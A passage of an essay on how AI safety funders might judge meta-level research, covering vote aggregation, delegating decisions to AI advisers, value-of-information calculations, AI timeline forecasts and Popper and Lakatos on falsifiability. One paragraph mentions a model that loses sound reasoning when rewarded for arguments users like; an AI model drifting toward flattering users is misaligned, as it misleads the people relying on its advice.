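| 2 | Longest wait | Lottery | Best chance of survival |

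If the option with the most first choices wins, the AI will give the bed to the patient with the best chance of survival. In a runoff between the two leading options, a lottery wins by five votes to four. If the voters compare the options in pairs, "longest wait" beats each of the others. They could also vote on which method to use, but if everyone prefers the method that leads to their favourite outcome, the votes will split as before, and each method will win if it is used to count them.

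Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views cannot replace the moral choice and "merely relocates it", often in a way that is hard to see. In the hospital example, whoever chooses the counting method thereby decides which rule is used to allocate the bed.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a related gap. Because people and theories disagree, it is rational to be uncertain both about what an AI should do and about how to handle that uncertainty. Developers therefore can't justify imposing their choice just by saying it is right. The problem extends beyond morality because an AI also has to respond to other kinds of reasons, and the different kinds interact. For instance, an AI that gives financial advice may have to weigh its client's interests against fairness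 to others.

Robinson argues that existing answers to the regress about moral uncertainty would have designers stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to put into practice. The answers above could have these faults. If designers built an AI to maximise expected choiceworthiness, people who reject that rule could ask why the designers' preferred rule should bind them. Trammell's series needs no final rule, but someone would have to find out how much credence people give to each rule at each order, and few people have an opinion about even the second order. Robinson proposes a new strategy, which she argues is better than the alternatives. To meet her own two tests, it must be less arbitrary than they are, and designers must be able to carry it out.

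Designers can also measure how much the stopping point matters. They could run several voting methods on 1,000 realistic cases from the hospital. If the methods agree on 950, the choice of method affects only 50 patients, and the designers can focus on justifying those decisions. If the methods agree on only 400, the choice affects the other 600, which gives whoever makes it a great deal of power.

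### Handing the choice to an AI adviser

A funder who asks a more capable AI which rule to use must still choose whether to follow its advice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is wise for a person to let an agent choose on their behalf. In the model, the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the choices open to it.

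Handing over every possible decision requires extraordinary trust. If the agent shares the person's values, the person must defer to all its estimates. If the person learns that the agent expects any quantity to be at least some amount, the person must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the agent must also be almost perfectly aligned. Whenever the person would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that act too.

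Handing over one kind of decision requires much less, and Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob knows one value that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But his payoff from an opened box is 4 higher than hers half the time and 3 lower the other half, so he sometimes opens a box that is bad for her or leaves a good one shut. If he decides, her average falls to about 1.92. Bob's knowledge raises her average by 0.33, but his different interests lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

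In another example the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it shut, since she would lose $12.50 on average by opening it. Bob can again rule out one value, but he judges gains and losses by their square roots, so he worries less than Alice does about the $400 loss. Letting him decide would still earn her about $23 on average, so she should hire him if he charges less than that. Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at $50 and conclude that she should hire him anyway. If Alice cares about money, as they assume, this is a mistake, because she would do better to leave every box shut. They score an avoided loss as a gain, and the fee makes the avoided losses larger.

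Reach can also make up for misalignment. Suppose Alice's three boxes give her an average of 0.67, while an agent with the same beliefs and values can also open two better ones and average 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if the agent kept 1 unit for itself. But an agent with access to more harmful options could leave her much worse off.

None of this ends the regress, because it all assumes that Alice knows what she values and maximises expected utility. If she were unsure whether to judge options by their average or worst-case outcome, she could not tell whether to delegate. Under the worst-case rule, she should leave the first box shut and keep Bob away from it, because he sometimes opens it when it contains −5. An AI adviser could tell her to go by the average, but she would then need a reason to trust its judgment about which rule to use.

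People usually gain that kind of trust by checking an adviser's record, which is hard for philosophical advice. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn from repeated trials whether to delegate, and their preliminary simulations settled on the best policy. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. It also requires the person to recognise a good result, which is difficult if they are unsure what makes a result good.

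*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives another reason for caution. Truths about geography are the same for everyone and fit together, so an AI can use what it knows about other cities to catch a mistake about whether Paris is west of Prague. The essay argues that truths about what to do are less systematic, which leaves more room for people's own agency and individuality. The less systematic these truths are, the less people can rely on an AI to decide for them. This would limit even an AI adviser that was excellent at science, though it matters less for a public funder, whose reasons should not depend much on who works there.

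An AI adviser could still do narrower work that a funder can check. It could apply every rule the funder finds credible to the same list of grants and report where the results differ. In the first example, a funder choosing between the grant for future people and one worth 3 on both theories would learn that the hopeful and cautious rules favour the same grant, and could then make that grant without deciding which rule is right.

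## What a study is worth before a choice

A funder that has chosen a rule can use it to work out what a study would be worth before paying for it. For example, a funder that maximises expected value might have to give its whole budget to one of two research agendas. Agenda A will certainly produce 10 units of value. Agenda B will produce 30 if its central idea works and nothing if it doesn't, and the funder thinks the idea has a 25% chance of working. B's expected value is 7.5, so the funder would choose A.

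### Perfect information

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to learn the truth. A quarter of the time, the clairvoyant would tell this funder that B works, and the funder would choose B and get 30. Otherwise the funder would choose A and get 10. The funder's average would rise from 10 to 15 (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10), so the clairvoyant's answer is worth 5.

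Economists call this gain the expected value of perfect information. If V(a, s) is the value of act a when the state of the world is s, E is an average weighted by probability, and max picks the best act, then

Value of perfect information = Eₛ[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)]

In the first term the funder chooses after learning the state, and in the second it chooses before learning it. No study of the same choice can add more than the difference between the two terms. Health economists therefore use this difference as a quick test of whether a trial could be worth running, as in *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, on trials of alcohol treatment for people with HIV in East Africa.

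The value of perfect information depends on how close the choice is. It is highest, about 6.7, when the funder gives B a one in three chance, because the two agendas then look equally good. It falls to 0.4 if the funder gives B only a 2% chance, and to 1 at 90%, when the funder would choose B anyway.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks funders choose badly, because funders calculate a study's value from their own probabilities. Overconfident funders will therefore see the least reason to check. For example, a funder that gives B a 2% chance, when the evidence supports 25%, will calculate that even a perfect study is worth only 0.4 and may refuse to buy one.

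### Imperfect information

Real researchers make mistakes. Suppose they reach the right verdict on B 80% of the time, whether or not B works. They will then give a favourable verdict 35% of the time, with 20 percentage points coming from cases where B works and 15 from cases where it doesn't. After a favourable verdict, B has a 20 in 35 chance of working, or 57%, and an expected value of 17.1. After an unfavourable one, the funder stays with A, which is worth 10. The funder's expected value with the study is 0.35 × 17.1 + 0.65 × 10 = 12.5, so the study is worth 2.5.

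The general formula, which *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information* applies to medical trials, adds the possible results x of the study:

Value of imperfect information = Eₓ[maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s) | x]] − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)]

The funder sees the result, revises its probabilities and picks the best act. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the formula averages over everything the study might find.

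| How often the study is right | Chance that B works after a favourable verdict | B's expected value then | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 33% | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 57% | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 75% | 22.5 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 30 | 5 |

The funder learns something from the 60% study, because a favourable verdict raises B's chance from 25% to 33%. But B is then worth exactly as much as A, so the funder gains nothing by switching and the study has no value for this choice.

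A study's accuracy can be misleading if its errors are mostly of one kind. A researcher who always predicted that B would fail would be right 75% of the time and still be useless. A funder who chooses a B that fails loses 10 by giving up A, while one who misses a B that works loses 20. A study that never predicts success for a B that fails, but identifies only half of the successes, is worth 2.5. A study that identifies every success, but wrongly predicts success for a third of the failures, is worth the same.

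Sometimes researchers can settle only part of the question. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term "expected value of partial perfect information" for the most that anyone could gain by learning one unknown. For example, B might work only if its mathematics is sound and AI companies adopt the result, each with an independent 50% chance. If the mathematics is sound, B has a 50% chance of working and an expected value of 15, which is 5 more than A. Since there is a 50% chance that the mathematics is sound, learning for certain whether it is sound is worth 2.5.

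Learning about adoption as well brings the total to 5. But the funder needs to ask about adoption only if the mathematics is sound. If each study costs 1 unit, commissioning both at the start costs 2, while commissioning the mathematics study first, and the adoption study only if needed, costs 1.5 on average and leads to the same choices.

### When free evidence helps

A person can always ignore evidence and do what they would have done without it, so free evidence should never make them worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back.

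Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on the jockey, and another is based on everything the bettor knows. On the theory Ayer was criticising, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second.

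Good answered that the bettor expects to do at least as well by using all the evidence. In his proof, someone who observes first can pick the best act for each possible result, while someone who doesn't has to pick one act for all of them. Picking the best act for each result cannot do worse than picking any single act. It does no better if one act is at least as good as the others whatever the result, as A is with the 60% study.

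Frank Ramsey had earlier proved an equivalent result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) worked out the value of sample information and gave later researchers much of their method.

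The theorem assumes that people know how far to trust the evidence. Suppose the funder believes a study is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. If the funder follows the study's verdicts, its average falls to about 9.4, so it would have done better to choose A without looking. Following a coin toss would give it 8.75. In this example, the funder does better choosing A than following any study that is right less than 60% of the time.

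AI safety funders rarely find out which agendas worked, so they can only guess how accurate a study is. A funder that overestimates a study's accuracy can do worse with the study than without it, even if the study is free.

### How much of the budget a study can take

Most studies cost something. If value rises in proportion to spending, a funder that spends a share c of its budget on the 80% study has 1 − c left for grants, which produces 12.5 × (1 − c) on average. This equals the 10 it could get from A without the study when c is 20%, so the study is worth at most a fifth of the budget.

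The 80% study, which raises the value of the choice from 10 to 12.5, is worth at most 20% of the budget. The limit is 20% rather than 25% because the money for the study comes out of the better-informed grants, which produce 12.5 per budget, not 10. The same calculation gives at most 27% for the 90% study and a third for perfect information. A funder that paid these maximum amounts would gain nothing. If the 80% study costs 5% of the budget, the funder ends up with about 11.9.

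A small grant to B may be a cheaper way to learn the same thing. If the funder puts 5% of its budget into B and early progress shows with 80% accuracy whether the idea works, its average is 12.25. The pilot does better than the separate study because the money also buys a small chance of success. Christiano wanted donors to support this kind of object-level work. A pilot is less useful if early progress says little about the final result, which was Braun's worry about ambitious research.

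### The limit on all orders of study together

The funder might pay for research into how to do the study better, then for research into how to do that research. Under level separation, it should judge each of these by its own costs and benefits. But however many studies it funds, it still chooses A or B, and it can average at most 15 by choosing correctly every time. Studies at all levels together can therefore add no more than 5, as long as they affect nothing except this choice.

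For example, each further order might halve the remaining errors.

| Highest order of study | How often the final verdict is right | Added by this order | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.625 | 4.375 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.3125 | 4.6875 |

Even if the series went on forever, the total would approach 5 without passing it. If each study costs 0.5 units from a separate research budget, the funder should stop after order 3. If the money comes out of the grants, the studies together can take at most a third of the budget, which is the break-even price of perfect information.

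A method for comparing agendas is worth at most 5 when the funder uses it once. A better way of choosing that method can only recover what the first method would have missed, which is 2.5 if the first method is right 80% of the time. This is a counterexample to the adviser's claim that a better way of choosing methods must be worth more than a better method because it operates at a higher level.

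Medical researchers have faced a small version of this problem in deciding when to keep studying the methods used to run trials. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* adds a sixth criterion, based on the value of information, to earlier advice on that decision. The first five were unlikely ever to justify stopping, because the evidence on trial methods is so sparse. It can stay sparse for decades, so a rule based only on whether uncertainty remains will nearly always lead to another study.

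### Findings that many people use

The limit rises when the same findings guide more than one choice. If ten funders of the same size all face the choice between A and B, perfect information could be worth up to 50 to them combined. An 80% study could be worth 25, more than twice what any one funder expects from its grants without the study.

Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, compared 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off after a weight-loss course. Four experts estimated how well the programme would work. The researchers then simulated 3,000 results for each trial, valued a year in full health at £20,000, and assumed that England's health service would use the findings for ten years. They estimated that twelve would be worth their cost.

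The largest trial for each of two groups of patients would cost the same and add almost the same value per patient.

| Patients who recently finished | Eligible patients a year | Value of the trial per patient | Value over ten years | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diabetes remission programme | 960 | £20.15 | £0.17m | £2.57m | −£2.4m |
| Any of the five programmes studied | 89,742 | £20.47 | £15.81m | £2.57m | +£13.2m |

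A larger trial was not always worth the extra cost. For people who had finished an ordinary behavioural weight-loss course, expanding a two-year trial from 500 to 2,000 participants would cost £569,500 more but add about £556,500 in value.

The inputs were uncertain even here. The researchers could recruit only four experts, and the only data on the programme came from a small feasibility study. But they could count the patients, price the trial and use an agreed value for a year of healthy life. An AI safety funder could count the grants that a finding might affect, but it has no agreed unit for measuring those grants' results, and the people it consults as experts might disagree about the value of an agenda by a factor of 100.

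Returns on B may fall if ten funders all move their money into it. The Total Portfolio Project, which builds tools for comparing charities and businesses as funding options, models this problem. In its model, each extra dollar produces less than the last, and some of the extra money displaces money from other funders. How quickly returns fall depends on what the group calls scalability. For instance, an agenda that needs a few rare specialists may gain little from a second $10 million.

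Displacement can make a study worthless. Suppose, in the case of the 80% study, that every dollar the funder moves into B leads other donors to take 60 cents out of it. If they put that money into projects as good as A, the study is worth 1 instead of 2.5. If they put it into projects that produce only 2 units per budget, B is worth about 8 to the funder even after a favourable verdict. The funder should then stay with A whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

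Under the model, uncertain agendas may be worth examining first, because a funder can put more money into an agenda it learns is excellent and leave one it learns is poor. Suppose the funder gives in proportion to an agenda's value per dollar, so the total good it does is proportional to that value squared. An agenda certain to be worth 10 per dollar scores 100. One equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 averages only 8 per dollar, but scores 128 if the funder can find out which before deciding how much to give. The Total Portfolio Project also counts the value of information as a reason to favour an opportunity, though it warns that its framework may miss crucial considerations in particular fields.

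### Options and problems missing from the list

The limit of 5 also assumes that the funder has listed everything it could do. Research may turn up an agenda C that nobody had proposed. If there is a 10% chance of finding one worth 100, the search is worth 9 even if it reveals nothing about A or B. This is consistent with the formula, because perfect information about a longer list of options can be worth more.

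*Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* argues that as more money enters effective altruism, donors use up the best known opportunities and the return on the next dollar falls. The fall is smaller if people discover new opportunities quickly. The main AI safety funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so searching for new research agendas may be worth more than comparing the old ones again.

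Anyone can justify a search by imagining a valuable enough discovery, but a funder can check the claim against its own records. If the best known agenda is worth 10, and two of the 50 exploratory studies the funder has paid for found one twice as good, the studies were worth an average of 0.04 × (20 − 10) = 0.4 each. The record may miss a rare discovery worth more than all the others together. Someone who relies on such a discovery should still say how likely it is, because a 1% chance of finding an agenda worth 100 is worth only 0.01 × (100 − 10) = 0.9.

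Problems that nobody has noticed are harder to include. A, which the funder thinks is certain to produce 10, may have an even chance of failing for a reason nobody has considered. A would then be worth 5 on average, and the funder would be wrong to prefer it to B. Just learning that the problem might exist would lead the funder to choose B and gain 2.5 on average. Learning for certain whether each agenda works would raise the funder's average result from 5 to 11.25, a gain of 6.25. Before discovering the problem, the funder would have calculated that no study could be worth more than 5.

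Wei Dai's hidden problems are of this kind. A funder's calculation includes only problems the funder already suspects, so it can't show that looking for hidden ones is a waste of money. But this gap doesn't show that the search is worthwhile either. In this example, the missing problem raises the limit by a quarter, which would not justify a research programme that costs most of the budget.

### The cost of waiting

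Grants may lose value while a funder waits for an answer. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of whether to run a larger medical trial, accounts for two drawbacks of further research, its price and the delay before doctors can act on a recommendation.

If safety grants lose 20% of their value each year, the 80% study is worth nothing if it delays all the grants by a year, even if the research is free. The delay reduces the grants' value from 12.5 to 10 (12.5 × 0.8 = 10), which is what they would be worth without the study.

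| Value that grants lose in a year | Longest useful delay for a free 80% study | For a free 90% study | For free perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 months | 36 months | 46 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 5½ months | 7 months |

Current forecasts suggest that the loss could be steep. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI.

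Suppose safety grants become worthless when AI can do all white-collar work, and the chance of that happening is the same each month until the end of 2027. The forecast then implies that grants lose between 31% and 60% of their value a year. At the lower rate, a free study that is 80% accurate could justify delaying grants by up to about seven months, and perfect information could justify about thirteen. At the higher rate, the limits are about three months and five months.

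The assumption that every grant becomes worthless on one day is too strong, because some results, such as a law or a trained team, would still be useful afterwards. But a three-year research project that starts now would lose much of its value if such AI arrived in 2027, and a short delay could make a one-year project finish too late.

The forecasts have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when AI could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues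 acknowledge that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

The change in forecasts affects which studies are worth waiting for. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance at 50% that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. If grants became worthless once that happened, a free 80% study would have been worth a delay of up to about nine months. By November, all the forecasters thought the replacement would probably happen in 2027, which cuts the longest useful delay to less than four and a half months. A funder that paused its grants in August for a nine-month study should now consider releasing them early.

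A funder that distrusts these forecasts can average over several. If it thinks a yearly loss of 10% is as likely as one of 60%, waiting six months preserves an average of about 79% of the value of its grants. The 80% study would then leave it with 9.9, slightly less than if it had funded A immediately.

Near deadlines also reduce the number of later choices that can use a finding. The best trial in the work by Breeze and colleagues gained £13.2 million because its findings would benefit ten years of patients. One year of use would have made the findings worth about £1.8 million, less than the trial's cost. A study of AI safety priorities that takes a year and goes out of date a year later has little time to produce enough benefit to justify doing it.

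If the funder keeps making grants during a six-month study and spends its budget evenly over two years, a quarter of the money goes to A before the study ends. The study then adds 1.9 instead of 2.5, but no grant is delayed. A near deadline is therefore a strong reason not to pause grants, though it counts less against doing the study.

### From a finding to a changed grant

Many studies fail before anyone has to decide whether to act on them. *Scientific review of protocols to enhance informativeness of global health clinical trials* cites an analysis in which 74% of trials fell short on four essential criteria for being useful to later decisions. Such a trial might recruit too few patients or address a question of no practical importance. If 74% of studies on research priorities were useless, a study worth 2.5 when it succeeds would be worth 0.65 on average. That estimate is probably too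 low, since a trial that misses a criterion may still provide some useful information.

Even a good report may not change a grant. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* describes how a research group estimates the value of its own advice. The model multiplies the chance that a report changes a funder's mind by the money at stake, the improvement in what the money buys and the number of years before the funder would have made the change anyway. It then compares the result with the cost of the research.

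In one example, a funder gives $1 million a year to health projects that save one year of healthy life per $1,000. Researchers try to redirect the money to projects that do so for $100. They have a 90% chance of finding a change worth making and a 30% chance that the funder then makes it, so their overall chance of success is 27%. The estimate credits them with only one year of redirected giving. If success were certain, their advice would save 9,000 more healthy years. Adjusting for the 27% chance and some smaller deductions brings the expected gain to about 2,260. The research costs about $115,000, or roughly $50 per healthy year saved.

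Rethink Priorities compares this with $50–100 for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In its other health example, a much less effective funder switches from projects that cost $20,000 per healthy year to projects that cost $250. The reported result is $89, but this assumes the research costs $88,000. The listed staff time, which is the same as in the first example, would cost about $115,000, and that raises the result to roughly $114. The research would then be slightly worse value than GiveWell's charities.

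Small changes in the guesses matter more. In the $50 example, the cost rises to $150 if the funder has a 10% chance of changing instead of 30%, or to $200 if the funder would have found the better projects by itself three months later. Rethink Priorities says that years of credit are extremely hard to estimate and that even a funder's own account of what it would have done may be unreliable. The model also leaves out a funder's cost of closing one programme and opening another.

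In a comparison from animal welfare, moving a funder from $20 to $10 per year saved buys 50,000 extra years for each $1 million, while moving one from $6 to $5 buys about 33,000. The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that a priorities researcher in AI safety might do more good by advising a new donor with poor grants than by refining the choices of an experienced one, as long as the new donor listens.

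AI safety has no equivalent of a healthy year, but a funder can still use the model to calculate how much advice must improve its grants to break even. With the same $115,000 cost, 27% chance and one year of credit, the advice has to make $1 million of grants about 43% better, or $10 million of grants about 4.3% better. The 27% already accounts for a short version of Hurford's chain of steps.

In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018), Carlson, Kim and colleagues tested what decision-makers do with such estimates. The executive committee of SWOG, a large American network for cancer trials, scored nine proposed trials, saw estimates of what each would be worth, and scored them again. The estimates ranged from a loss of $2.1 billion to a gain of $16.5 billion.

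The losses seem surprising given Good's theorem, since people can ignore a trial's findings. Carlson and colleagues found that all nine estimates were positive when they counted only the benefit to patients, but five became negative when they included costs. This is presumably because a successful trial could lead doctors to prescribe drugs that cost more than the benefit was worth. A finding can therefore do harm by the funder's standards if the people who act on it care about different things.

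The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals, and the ranking changed enough that a fixed budget might have funded a different set of trials. Six scores moved in the direction of the estimate and two moved the other way. The proposal with the highest estimate started with the worst score and kept it. No recommendation switched between approval and rejection.

If each estimate had had a 27% chance of reversing a recommendation, the chance that none of the nine would do so was only about 6%. The comparison is rough, because the committee also had to consider scientific quality and feasibility, and some estimates supported what it already intended to do. Still, 42% of the members who answered a survey wanted to add the estimates to their reviews, and only 17% were opposed. A funder's approval of a study is therefore poor evidence that the study will change its grants.

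## When a meta-level claim can be shown wrong

Suppose a funder pays for five studies of its priorities and then makes the same grants it had planned. A sceptic would conclude that such studies don't work, while a supporter might conclude that the funder is even worse at using evidence than people thought and needs more help. If the supporter would also have counted five changed grants as a success, nothing the funder did could have counted against their view.

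The philosopher Karl Popper had the same complaint about the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He could think of no human behaviour that would contradict either theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of one man who drowns a child and another who dies trying to save one. A follower of Freud could explain the murder as repression and the rescue as sublimation, in which a person turns the same desire to a better use. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight by a particular amount, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington checked during an eclipse in 1919.

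A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Popper didn't think such claims were meaningless or useless, and he expected researchers to find ways of testing some of them later. People also use the word "unfalsifiable" for claims with less serious faults.

| Claim | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Our panel would pick better grants if its members voted in secret" | Untested | Try it |
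| "Teaching decision theory now will lead to better AI laws in 2040" | Slow to test | Wait, or find an earlier sign |
| "Better judgment would make a big difference to AI safety" | Vague | Specify whose judgment and how big a difference |
| "There are serious problems we have not noticed" | Unfalsifiable | Add a search and a date |

A slow test can still be severe. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. The comet came back 72 years after Newton published the theory, when Newton and Halley were both dead. If it had not appeared, astronomers would have known that something was wrong.

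Vagueness is most harmful after the results are known, because supporters can then pick whatever meaning fits the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's remedy, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

### Problems that nobody has noticed

The claim that people are missing serious AI safety problems is close to Wei Dai's, and Popper would have classed it with "unicorns exist". Finding a unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but nobody can search everywhere to prove that they don't. Likewise, if researchers discover a serious new AI safety problem next year, they will have shown that people were missing one today, but if they discover none, there may still be one they haven't noticed.

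The claim may still be very probable. Suppose a review found that researchers had identified a serious new problem in eight of the past ten years. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, puts the chance of another discovery next year at 9 in 12, or 75%.

Years of fruitless searching should make people less confident that serious unnoticed problems exist. How much less confident depends on how likely a year's search is to find such a problem if one exists.

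| Years without a discovery | Search finds one 30% of the time | 5% of the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 71% | 80% |

None of these figures reaches zero, so nobody can refute the claim outright. But someone who expects searches to work would have nearly abandoned the claim after ten years. Someone who thinks nobody can find the problems can stay at 80% forever, but then has no reason to fund a search. That belief might still be a reason to delay AI.

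Adding a deadline makes the claim falsifiable. For example, "Researchers will identify at least one serious new problem by the end of 2028" could turn out false, if someone decides in advance who will judge which problems are serious.

### What counts as evidence

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

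Odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a critic gives even odds to the claim that AI safety funders choose badly, and then a large project fails. Ambitious projects often fail even when funders choose well, so the critic might put the chance of failure at 70% if funders choose badly and 60% if they choose well. The failure then raises the odds that funders choose badly to 7 to 6, or a probability of 54%. Success would have lowered the probability to 43%.

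The critic expected a failure with a probability of 65%, and 0.65 × 54% + 0.35 × 43% is about 50%, the critic's starting probability. This weighted average always equals the starting probability, so if one result would make a person more confident, the opposite result has to make them less confident. The supporter who took both changed and unchanged grants as evidence for meta-level work was therefore mistaken, however plausible each explanation sounded alone.

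Popper's test is the extreme case, in which the observation cannot happen if the claim is true. He would have rejected the rest of this reasoning because, as Lakatos recounts, he argued that every theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. That is more plausible for a law of nature, which covers unlimited cases, than for a claim about one funder's next 50 grants.

### A term that covers everything

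People can protect a meta-level claim from evidence by defining its main term very broadly. Connor Leahy made this charge against metaphilosophy, which he thought people reach "by definition" if they think hard enough about any problem. Dai's own essay, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, comes close to agreeing when it suggests that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy" from any nontrivial problem that makes people ask meta questions.

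Suppose a baker asks why dough rises, and a chemist explains. If the baker then asks why anyone should trust an experiment, that is philosophy of science, and asking how philosophers could ever settle the matter is metaphilosophy. The baker would reach metaphilosophy by asking questions of this kind whether or not it had anything to do with bread. So Leahy is right about this argument. Being able to get from AI safety to metaphilosophy in the same way is no evidence that AI safety depends on it.

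Dai's definition of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* does exclude most engineering, which has established methods. He also makes a much narrower claim, that AI may turn out worse at philosophy than at other tasks. One reason he gives is that a model might learn good philosophy from its training text and then lose that ability when developers reward it for arguments that users like. Another participant in the discussion expected a sufficiently general AI to be quite good at philosophy, because clarifying its own concepts would help it with everything else. These predictions conflict, so an experiment could favour one of them.

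Another commenter saw the same problem in arguments about whether the universe is a simulation. Supporters can defend a version so general that it fits everything and gives no reason to expect one thing rather than another. They then draw practical conclusions that only a narrower version could support. Someone else asked Dai for an important practical problem that only metaphilosophy could solve. Asking for such an example is a good way to find out which version of a claim a person has in mind.

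Sceptics can make their claims unfalsifiable too. One commenter defined philosophy as the areas where people don't agree on what would count as success. On that definition, an area stops being philosophy once people do agree, so no success can count against the claim that "philosophy never makes progress".

"Judgment" needs an equally careful definition. If good judgment means whatever produces good grants, the claim that good judgment improves grants can't be shown wrong.

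### Explaining away failure

Scientists often explain away a failed prediction, and they are sometimes right. In the early 19th century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper approved because the explanation led to a new prediction that could have failed. He criticized Marxists who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without identifying what those people had done or what to expect next.

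Lakatos thought Popper was too quick to call a theory refuted, since every theory faces facts it can't explain. He preferred to judge a whole research programme, a series of theories with the same central ideas. Researchers protect those ideas and change the assumptions around them. For example, astronomers can't use Newton's laws alone to predict what will appear in the night sky. They must add assumptions about the planets' positions and masses.

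Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its new versions predict facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if researchers only adjust it to fit what they already know, or if its new predictions keep failing. He considered Newton's and Einstein's programmes progressive and Marxism degenerating.

Meta-level work can be judged in the same way. Its central idea, that better choices multiply the value of later work, is too general to test on its own. Supporters have to add assumptions, for example that a certain kind of report will change a certain funder's grants. When the report changes nothing, they may reasonably keep the central idea and say the report arrived after the funder had set its budget. That explanation implies that reports delivered a month before the budget meeting will do better. If those reports fail too, and supporters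 next blame the writing style and then the funder's culture, the programme is degenerating.

Theory seldom predicts facts of this kind, but Lakatos had a standard for it as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his attack on Rudolf Carnap, who tried to show how facts support scientific theories. Each attempt raised technical problems, and solving those raised more, until the programme was producing papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos didn't mind if researchers ended up solving a different problem, as long as it was more interesting and important than the original. He considered a programme degenerating if its researchers solved only problems that the programme had created. A funder could apply this standard to foundational theory by asking, for each result, who outside the programme had wanted the answer.

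Lakatos later accepted a change to his standard that could save funders a lot of time. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, so under the original standard it did not count as a new prediction. His colleague Elie Zahar suggested that a known fact should count if nobody had designed the theory to explain it. By the same reasoning, a funder can test a new method on grants it made five years ago, if the people who designed the method did not know how those grants turned out.

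### Results that are always due later

Supporters can also say, often correctly, that the results have not come in yet. Lakatos wanted people to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to produce results. Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory, because it was too small for their instruments.

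It is easy to judge a research programme too soon, as Lakatos himself did. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to explain the change, which put the environmental programme ahead.

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that a standard allowing time for development has no practical force without a time limit, because an apparent decline may come just before a long advance. But one can ask of any limit, "why not wait a little longer?"

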